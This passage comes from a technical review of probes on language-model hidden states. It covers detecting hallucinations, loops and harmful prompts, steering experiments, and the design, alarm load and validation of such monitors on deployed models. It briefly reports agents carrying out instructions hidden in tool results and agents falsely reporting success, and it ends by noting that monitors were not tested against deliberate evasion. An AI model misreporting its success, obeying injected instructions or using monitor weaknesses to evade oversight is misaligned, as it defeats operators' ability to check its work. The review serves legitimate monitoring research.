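| From another false run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| None (new sample from the prompt) | 10.4% | 48 |

The repair rate is clearly above that of a new sample (p = 0.025) but only marginally above that of a state from a different prompt (p = 0.056), and neither p-value is corrected for testing 28 layers. The rate is also unstable. The table's first row, from layer 20, represents eight repairs in 24 trials. For other experiments at the same layer and step, Akarlar reports rates of 29.2, 20.8 and 12.5 percent, or seven, five and three repairs in 24 trials. Patching four successive steps instead of one raised the rate from 12.5 to 33.3 percent. Akarlar takes this as evidence that escape requires sustained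 intervention, but repeats of a single condition differed by at least as much.

The corruption experiment has no matching control, which would measure how often a correct run turns false after receiving a state from another correct run. Akarlar instead compares the corruption rate with 10.4 percent, the rate at which new samples were correct. False answers were already common in the original, unpatched samples, where the 27 prompts gave false completions 55 percent of the time and correct ones 32 percent. The 87.5 percent corruption rate is also the highest of 28 layers, and other experiments at the same layer gave 58 to 67 percent for a single patched step.

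The asymmetry may therefore partly reflect the model's preference for false answers on these prompts. It could also arise because a correct answer needs several components to work at once. Akarlar interprets it as the effect of a stable region that traps false answers. That interpretation would need testing on more prompts and larger models.

### Hallucination basins

Cherukuri and Varshney define this trap mathematically. For each layer, they take a reference state μ(l), the average hidden state over about 1,000 uninformative inputs such as "The" or "Hello". A hallucination basin is the set of states within a distance r of μ(l), provided that paths entering it stay there and that states inside it produce the same output whatever the input. A hallucination would then be an answer the model gives after its hidden state has fallen back to this default and lost the details of the question.

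If, as their proof of trapping assumes, every layer in a block multiplies the distance to the reference state by at most α, where α is below 1, then after k layers

‖h(l+k) − μ(l+k)‖ ≤ αᵏ r.

With α = 0.8, ten layers would reduce the distance to at most 11 percent of r. The derivation is sound, but it does not show whether real layers shrink distances this way when a model hallucinates.

The main experiments use labeled answers to compute the average state of true answers and the average state of false ones, then classify new answers by their distance from each. This differs from the definition, because the average state of false answers need not be the default state. The table gives the AUROC of this classification at the best layer for four of the six models. MuSiQue contains questions that require several steps.

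| Model | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | TruthfulQA | HaluEval summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not tested | 0.57 | 0.94 | not tested |
| Mistral 7B | not tested | 0.70 | 0.94 | not tested |

The theory predicts clear basins for questions with one right answer, and overlapping basins for summaries and common misconceptions. The small models roughly fit this prediction, but the two larger ones show the opposite pattern, separating misconceptions well and ordinary questions poorly. The perfect score on MuSiQue appears at layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, where a difference in wording or format is a more likely cause than a failure to recall facts.

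One theorem also implies a trend opposite to the measured one. It gives a lower bound on the ratio between the spread of true and false states, and the bound grows with the number of valid answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the measured ratio was lower for summaries, which have many valid answers (1.45), than for questions with one (4.6 and 10.0).

Cherukuri and Varshney also moved hidden states from true answers towards the centre of the false ones during generation, and reported that the probability of hallucination rose. But that probability came from a classifier trained on the hidden states, so the move would tend to raise it even if the text stayed correct. The test covered five prompts, and it shows that the intervention changes the classifier's score but not that it makes answers false.

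### Steering that corrected nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested whether changing the hidden state corrects wrong answers. They asked seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict wrong answers. At the layer where the probe worked best, they then added or subtracted a "hallucination direction" at three strengths each, changing the hidden state at the end of the prompt. None of the 42 combinations of model, sign and strength turned a wrong answer into a right one.

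A likely reason for this failure is that the models often did not know the answer. The two smallest models answered only 13 and 10 percent of the questions correctly, and steering a model towards truth in general cannot supply a missing fact. The distinction between reading and steering directions does not explain the failure, because Roy and colleagues steered along the difference between the class averages, the kind of direction that worked better for Sadeghi and Becker.

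A rate of exactly zero is still surprising, since even random pushes usually correct a few nearly tied answers. Roy and colleagues do not report how often steering changed the answer at all. The push may have been too weak to change answers, or strong enough to damage the text. Their result rules out this method, which changes one layer at one position, but not steering in general.

### Output confidence and the signal before the first token

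Roy and colleagues also compared the probes with output confidence, which is the length-adjusted product of the token probabilities. The table shows the AUROC of both.

| Model | Parameters | Probe, best of five positions | Output confidence | Probe before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
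| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Confidence did better than the probe in all five models with 410 million parameters or more, even though the probe's figure is its best result from five positions. Size may not be the deciding factor, because the result changes with the task. On mathematics, Yuan and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.95 for their probe and 0.68 for the probability of the text. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) reports that confidence measures did no better than chance on two 7-billion-parameter models, while methods using hidden states did far better. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), probes had no consistent advantage over confidence across six models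 that write code.

A stricter test is whether hidden states improve a detector that already uses other signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a baseline from the prompt, the answer's text and form, the token probabilities and the agreement between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.004 when the model had to recall security identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions when the baseline included the full response.

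According to Roy and colleagues, the probe's remaining advantage is that it works before the model generates anything. A system could therefore look up a source or decline to answer without first showing the user a false statement. Their early signal is weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.663. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) also finds that confidence read from the prompt alone is informative but less accurate than confidence read after the answer, partly because every answer to the same question gets the same score.

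Output probabilities can give almost as early a warning. The model computes the probabilities for the first token in the same pass as the hidden state that the probe reads, before it chooses a token. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, measured the entropy H of the 100 most likely candidates for the first meaningful token and defined confidence as

1 − H / log 100.

On short factual questions, its average AUROC was 0.82 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 0.79 for measuring whether several sampled answers agree in meaning. If the answer starts with filler, a system has to generate those tokens first, but it can hide them from the user.

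Sadeghi and Becker directly compared a probe on the end of the prompt with this kind of entropy. Among wrong answers, the probe was better in two of three models at identifying questions for which another attempt could succeed. It was no better in any model at separating uncertain errors from confident ones. A probe can therefore add information before the model generates its first token, although the entropy is also available that early.

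### Copying a state and adding a direction

The 33.3 percent repaired by patching and the zero repaired by steering may seem to conflict, but the interventions supply different information. Patching also amounts to adding a vector:

h(correct) = h(false) + (h(correct) − h(false)).

The vector in brackets comes from two runs of the same prompt, so it can contain the specific difference between "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon". A steering vector is the same for every question, so it cannot contain the answer to each one. It can help only if the model already encodes the answer and needs only a general change in its hidden state to output it.

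The hidden state sometimes contains the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In a task that required recalling an earlier value, *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that a probe on the final layer could recover the correct value in 74 percent of the trials the model got wrong. But this required a probe trained to identify particular values, and a single truth direction does not identify them.

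Steering is more effective when the desired change is the same for every question, such as declining to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), steering Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence reduced the share of questions it declined from 66.5 to 7.0 percent. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) also changed how often a newer Gemma model declined by steering a direction linked to its stated confidence. Similarly, Reinforced Mode Regulation reduced repetition without information about what text should come next.

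Sadeghi and Becker measured both refusals and corrections. They steered three models towards "unknown" and counted how many wrong answers turned into refusals. They called an error uncertain if at most two of five further samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did.

| Model | Uncertain errors, more refusals | Confident errors, more refusals | Recoverable errors corrected | Corrected by a random push |
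|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +44 points | +5 points | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +30 points | +4 points | 3% | 6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +18 points | +2 points | 3% | 9% |

Recoverable errors are those for which at least one of the five samples was correct. There were only 33 to 71 of them per model, so the last two columns are imprecise, but they show no evidence that steering retrieves facts better than a random push. Steering also leaves most confident errors in place, and entropy misses these errors too.

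When a decision has only two outcomes, steering can produce the right answer just by pushing the model toward one of them. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 7B identify urgent cases among 400 patient messages. A probe distinguished urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, yet the model recognized only 65 of the 144 urgent ones. Strong steering corrected 19 of the 79 missed cases and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 and made 5 wrong, while a random direction corrected 7. These counts cover only urgent cases, so strong steering may have made the model call more messages urgent, including harmless ones, without making it better at telling them apart.

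Patching a full state doesn't guarantee a repair either. Yuan and colleagues copied states from correct mathematics solutions into new attempts at the same problems. Accuracy in the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 65 to 35 percent, and to zero when they averaged the two states with equal weight. They conclude that the error signal is diagnostic, not causal. The experiment doesn't rule out a causal role, because a state taken from one solution may not fit the text of another, and an average of two workable states may not fit either text.

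Patching only part of the state would be a more direct test. For a probe direction w of length 1, the change would be

h′ = h(false) + [(h(correct) − h(false)) · w] w.

An experimenter could patch the false run's hidden state only along the probe's direction, which would give it the correct run's probe score and leave every other direction unchanged. They could then compare this patch with the full patch and with an equally large change in a random direction, using the same prompts and checking the answers. If the probe-direction patch repaired about as many runs as the full patch, the probe would be measuring a cause of the failure. If it repaired no more than the random change, the useful information would lie in directions the probe doesn't measure.

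## Using these signals to monitor deployed models

A monitor can be useful even if its signal does not cause the failure, because it only has to pass the case to something that can handle it. On live traffic, however, most answers are sound, nobody has labeled the failures, and every alarm takes time or money to handle. Several companies have run probes under these conditions, though mostly to detect dangerous or private content rather than model mistakes.

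### Probes already in use

Google's probes detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed the deployed version. The probe reads one middle layer while the model processes the prompt, scores each token and combines the scores into one.

Long prompts make it difficult to combine token scores into a single score for the whole prompt. Suppose each ordinary token scores −1, each of the ten tokens in a harmful request scores +5, and the alarm goes off above 0. If the prompt contains the request and five ordinary tokens, the average is +3. If the prompt is 1,000 tokens long, the average is −0.94 and the alarm does not go off. Taking the highest average over any ten neighboring tokens gives +5 in both cases. But a longer prompt contains more ten-token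 windows, so it is more likely that some harmless passage will score high by chance.

Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that uses windows of ten tokens, with learned weights inside each window. They trained it only on short prompts. The table compares it with several alternatives. The overall error covers nine test sets and weights false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

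| Detector | Missed attacks in long prompts | False positives on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
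| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Training on long prompts worked about as well as the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The best results came from pairing the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decides the clear cases, and Flash judges those with scores between two thresholds. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide.

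Anthropic has also studied using a probe as a first filter for a larger classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to recognize prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The best of their probes that need little computation takes a moving average of the token scores and uses its highest value. By their illustrative figures, it adds 0.1 percent to the main model's computation and performs between two separate classifiers that add 2 and 9 percent. Placed before the largest classifier, it cut the computation needed for screening more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy.

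Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, turned this idea into a system for live traffic. A linear probe screens every exchange using all of the model's layers. A second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier, then checks the exchanges flagged by the first. In a shadow deployment, the system ran alongside the live service without acting on its verdicts and flagged 0.05 percent of traffic. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of their earlier classifier, which read every exchange in full.

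More broadly, probes can flag any conversation that might lead to serious harm. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that probes matched medium-sized language-model monitors while using about a millionth of the computation. They also propose using probes as a first filter. A post about the work, also called *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, reports that the probe wrongly flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit", apparently because of the word "emergency".

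The Japanese company Rakuten uses probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that it can filter them out before further processing. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system, but it is a developer's own account, published by Goodfire, the interpretability company that helped build it. The probes read a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, that runs beside the main one. A sparse autoencoder splits each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and a classifier reads those features. This method reached an F1 score, which combines the share of targets found with the share of alarms that are right, of 96 percent, compared with 51 percent when the developers asked the same Llama model to find the items. But a smaller text classifier trained for the task found as many items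 exactly and more items partially.

All of these systems classify content, and none uses the shape of a hidden-state path to catch a model's own failures. Anthropic's later probe comes closest in form, because a linear probe on several layers can use the differences between them. The fingerprints of Min and colleagues measure every layer's update, but they are a research method for countering attacks, and they performed near chance at predicting wrong answers.

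### What an alarm is worth when failures are rare

Let π be the share of cases that fail, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On one of the models Duan and colleagues tested, their loop alarm caught 76 percent of looping traces (d) and went off in 28 percent of normal ones (f). If 1 percent of traces loop, 10,000 traces contain 100 loops. The alarm would catch 76 of them and also go off in 2,772 of the 9,900 normal traces, so only about 1 alarm in 37 would be correct. A service that produces 1,000 traces an hour would get about 285 alarms an hour. If each alarm took two minutes to check, the service would need nine or ten people checking alarms full time.

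The next table shows the share of alarms that are correct at other false positive rates, assuming the detection rate stays at 76 percent. In practice, a stricter threshold also lowers the detection rate.

| False positive rate | 1% of cases fail | 10% of cases fail |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 5% | 13% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 99% |

Content filters can reach the false positive rates in the lower rows of the table. Anthropic's system flagged 0.05 percent of all traffic, so its false positive rate was at most about 0.05 percent. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe combined with a text classifier on the high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues. At a threshold meant to keep the false positive rate to at most 5 percent, the combination detected 64 percent of the high-stakes inputs, and its actual false positive rate was 0.7 percent. The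 text classifier alone detected 38 percent, with a false positive rate of 0.3 percent. If 1 percent of inputs were high-stakes, about half of the combined monitor's alarms would be correct.

Loop alarms can also do much better than 28 percent. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, using three open models. They trained a linear probe on one layer to flag a loop and the 256 tokens before it, and set the threshold so that at most 5 percent of the normal responses in a validation set raised an alarm. The table shows the results on new prompts, with random alarms at the same false positive rate as the reference for timing.

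| Model | AUROC | Normal responses flagged | Loops with first alarm before the start | Same, random alarms | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 5.6% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 5.4% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 5.2% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The timing figures cover only loops that set off an alarm, but at least 99 percent of loops did so in each model. If 1 percent of responses looped, about 15 percent of the Apertus alarms would be right, compared with under 3 percent in the earlier example. The hidden states also seem to add useful information here, because six simple measures of length, repetition and confidence gave early warning little more often than random alarms did. However, De Negri and colleagues did not train a text classifier for comparison. In Apertus and Llama, loops usually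 start after a normal response would have ended, so the probe may partly detect length. The share of early alarms fell to 20 percent for Llama and 12 percent for Mistral on prompts from two sources not used in training.

Monitors that read only text have the same base-rate problem. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that wrongly report success. When allowed to flag 10 percent of runs, it catches 72 percent of the false reports, but half of its alarms are wrong. These figures imply that about 7 percent of the runs were false successes. If false successes were ten times rarer and both error rates stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 12 would be right.

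Repeated checks raise the false positive rate further. If each step of a healthy run has a chance p of setting off the alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a false alarm rate of 5 percent per step, Gao gives a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a ten-step run and a 64 percent chance in a twenty-step run. These figures assume that the steps are independent. Scores at neighboring steps tend to be similar, so the true chance is usually lower, but it can't be calculated from the per-step rate alone. Operators who want to limit interrupted runs therefore have to measure false alarms per run.

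### Frequent warnings from an accurate robot monitor

A robot study shows how far AUROC and alarm load can diverge. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) used five simulated tasks to test OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle lowered the model's success rate from 57 to 17 percent. At every step, they recorded activations inside one feed-forward layer and used a logistic regression probe to recognize the last 15 steps before a failure.

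Within failed runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.972. A baseline that measured how much the chosen action varied when the image shifted slightly had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. Mahato and Ren set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores from runs with unaltered images. In those same runs, the probe raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run.

The two results are compatible because the AUROC compares steps only within failed runs, so it doesn't measure how high the scores rise in other runs. A long run also gives the monitor many chances to go off. If it starts a warning at 1 step in 150, it will average more than three warnings in a run of 500 steps. Steps that precede a failure are also rare, so only about 35 percent of the steps the probe flagged in failed runs preceded one, averaged over the possible detection rates.

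The 3.32 warnings may not all have been false. "Clean" here means that the images were unaltered, and the model still failed in 43 of 100 runs with them. Each warning also replaced the robot's action with a dummy action, which changed the rest of the run.

Other features of the experiment may have inflated the probe's AUROC. Training and test runs shared their tasks, starting positions and random seed, so the probe may have recognized familiar situations. It may also have detected how far the task had progressed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

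### Access, storage and model updates

Only someone who runs a model can read its hidden states. That includes a company serving its own model and anyone running an open model on their own hardware. A customer who uses a closed model through a commercial service usually gets the text and at most some token probabilities.

For those with access to a model's hidden states, reading one layer adds almost no overhead, because the model computes it anyway. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Gao found that copying one layer's states added no measurable delay to single requests and 0.067 percent to batches of eight. These figures exclude the probe's own computation, which is tiny for a linear probe.

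Storing whole paths is expensive. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers and hidden states of 5,120 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes

48 × 5,120 × 2 = 491,520 bytes,

or about 0.49 megabytes. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes 4.9 gigabytes, while its text takes roughly 40 kilobytes. One layer alone takes about 0.1 gigabytes. A live monitor can avoid most of this by computing its score as the states arise and discarding them. Testing a new measure on old cases then requires running the model again on the saved text.

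Updating a model can make a probe perform worse. The probe's weights refer to the directions in which one particular model stores information, and further training can change those directions. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) lists a separate probe for each of many open models, including three successive Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. Even a change in numerical precision can reduce performance. When Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, accidentally used different precisions for training and testing, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, although the model was the same. An operator therefore needs to retest the probe on labeled cases after every update and retrain it if performance has dropped.

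A monitor's alarm threshold can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Gao set thresholds to keep false alarms at or below 10 percent for agents exposed to instructions hidden in tool results. On new tasks, two monitors that read hidden states had false alarm rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent. A monitor that used only visible information also reached 20.0 percent, so the main problem was the change in tasks.

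### Reading a separate observer model

One way around the access problem is to run the finished answer through a second model and probe that model instead. Rakuten's system does this, and Rathmayr and colleagues tested the approach on hallucinations. Their second model processes retrieved passages, a question and an answer in one pass, without generating text. The method averages the hidden states of the answer's tokens at a middle layer, compresses the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. It doesn't use a trajectory, since it takes states from only one layer and ignores token order.

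The probe was trained on 15,090 answers with human labels and tested on 2,700 others. The answers came from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. With four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was between 0.879 and 0.894. Asking the same observers directly whether an answer contained unsupported claims gave only 0.418 to 0.728, though with a single untuned prompt. A text classifier trained to mark unsupported passages reached 0.864, and averaging its score with the best probe's gave 0.924.

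The probe does not depend heavily on answer length. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.664, but when Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.881. The probe also does not seem to depend on learning each model's style. Leaving one of the six models out of training lowered the AUROC by at most about 0.02.

Its weak spots are more serious:

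- **Rare hallucinations.** GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hallucinated in only about 10 percent of their answers. On these answers, the best probe's F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall.
- **Mixed test data.** The six models hallucinated at very different rates, so the probe could gain by recognizing which answers came from a weaker model. Calculated for each model separately, the best probe's AUROC averaged 0.857 instead of 0.894.
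- **Summaries.** The AUROC was 0.770 to 0.838 on summaries in the main test and 0.643 to 0.704 on those of another benchmark, HaluEval.
- **Narrow scope.** All six models date from 2023, and all the text is in English.

The observer also runs only after the answer is finished, so this version cannot warn in advance. A pass took 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-center graphics processor. The probe checks only whether the passages support the answer. If a passage is wrong, an answer that repeats the error will count as supported.

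An observer can access the first model's internal uncertainty only as far as the text reflects it. This may matter less than it seems, because Yeh and colleagues found that another model's hidden states worked almost as well as the agent's own. Gao argues that a model's hidden states follow entirely from its input and weights, so they can make information about an outcome easier to extract but can't add to what the full input already provides. Rathmayr and colleagues did not measure how much accuracy the observer loses compared with the first model's own hidden states.

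### Choosing a response to an alarm

The right response depends on what the evidence suggests and on what a false alarm would cost.

| Evidence | Response | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Answers vary between attempts, or the trace looks like a near miss | Resample | one more attempt, which may replace a right answer |
| A claim lacks support | Retrieve a source and answer again | a delay |
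| The score falls between clearly safe and clearly bad | Pass to a stronger checker | the checker's computation |
| The next action is costly or hard to undo | Ask a person | the person's time |
| The text already repeats, or success is very unlikely | Stop | possibly the loss of a good result |

Most hidden-state scores do not show which row applies. For example, the probes of Subhnil and colleagues barely distinguished problems beyond the model's ability from solutions that went wrong partway through. Resampling also does not correct an error that the model repeats every time. A stronger checker is therefore a sensible default for an uncertain alarm.

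A checker can make even a poor alarm useful. In the loop example, the alarm passes on 2,848 of 10,000 traces. Suppose a checker detects 90 percent of the loops it receives and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal traces, regardless of the first alarm's output. It confirms about 68 loops and 28 normal traces, so 71 percent of the final alarms are right. If the checker ran on all 10,000 traces, it would detect 90 loops and wrongly flag 99 normal traces. Using the alarm first therefore reduces the checker's workload by 72 percent but misses 22 loops that the checker alone would detect. For exact repetition, a simple text comparison would take less compute than either approach.

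Stopping a run automatically requires far stronger evidence than flagging it for review. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a monitor that measures how often an agent returns to states it has already visited, without reading hidden states. At its strictest setting on one set of coding runs, the monitor caught only 11.3 percent of the failures but raised no false alarms in the test. The paper recommends that setting for automatic resets. Half the alarms from the detector in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* are wrong, and that paper recommends using it only to decide which runs a person should review.

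Even when a monitor predicts failures accurately, acting on its predictions may not help, because interrupting an agent can derail it. Evaluations should therefore test the monitor together with the intervention it will trigger.

### A protocol for validating a monitor

The studies of deployed and experimental monitors suggest the following procedure:

1. **Define the case and the moment.** Decide whether one case is an answer, a run or a user's whole task, and at which point the monitor must decide. The false positive rate applies to that unit.
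2. **Hold out whole tasks.** Keep repeated attempts, shared starting positions and variants of one prompt on the same side of the split. Also test on at least one kind of task that contributed nothing to training.
3. **Build baselines without hidden states.** Use length, position, output confidence, a repetition check and a trained text classifier. Each should see only what is available when the monitor decides.
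4. **Fix the false positive rate.** Set every detector's threshold on separate healthy cases, at the same target, and do not change it afterwards.
5. **Test once.** Report detection and the actual false positive rate, together with how early the alarms come and how they are spread across types of task.
6. **Calculate the alarm load.** For N cases per hour, expect N(πd + (1 − π)f) alarms per hour, and state what share would be right at a realistic failure rate.
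7. **Test the response.** Compare the full system with no intervention and with equally frequent random alarms, counting solved tasks as well as costs.
8. **Run it silently on live traffic.** Check the alarm rate before the monitor can act, and repeat the calibration after changes to the model or its use.

The third step matters because a rule can have an excellent AUROC without giving any early warning. De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that flags a response only when it reaches the token limit. Because every loop in their data ran to that limit, the rule had an AUROC of at least 0.998 in all three models. Among 27 probes for Apertus, ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with ranking by how much of the period before a loop each probe flagged.

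The fourth step requires more healthy cases than many studies have. An operator needs at least 59 independent healthy cases to be 95 percent confident that the false positive rate is at most 5 percent, and 299 for 1 percent, by the same calculation as for the abort cascade's recall. Ten attempts at one task do not count as ten independent cases. In Gao's test on web agents, the probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent healthy cases for calibration. That was too few to set a threshold for even a 10 percent false positive rate, so the monitor could not raise any alarms.

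Having enough healthy cases still does not guarantee good detection. In Gao's test with hidden instructions, one probe had an AUROC of 0.922 over single attempts, but at the threshold for 5 percent false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

Tests on accidental failures do not show how well a monitor would work against deliberate evasion, or after training that favors changes to the signal it reads.
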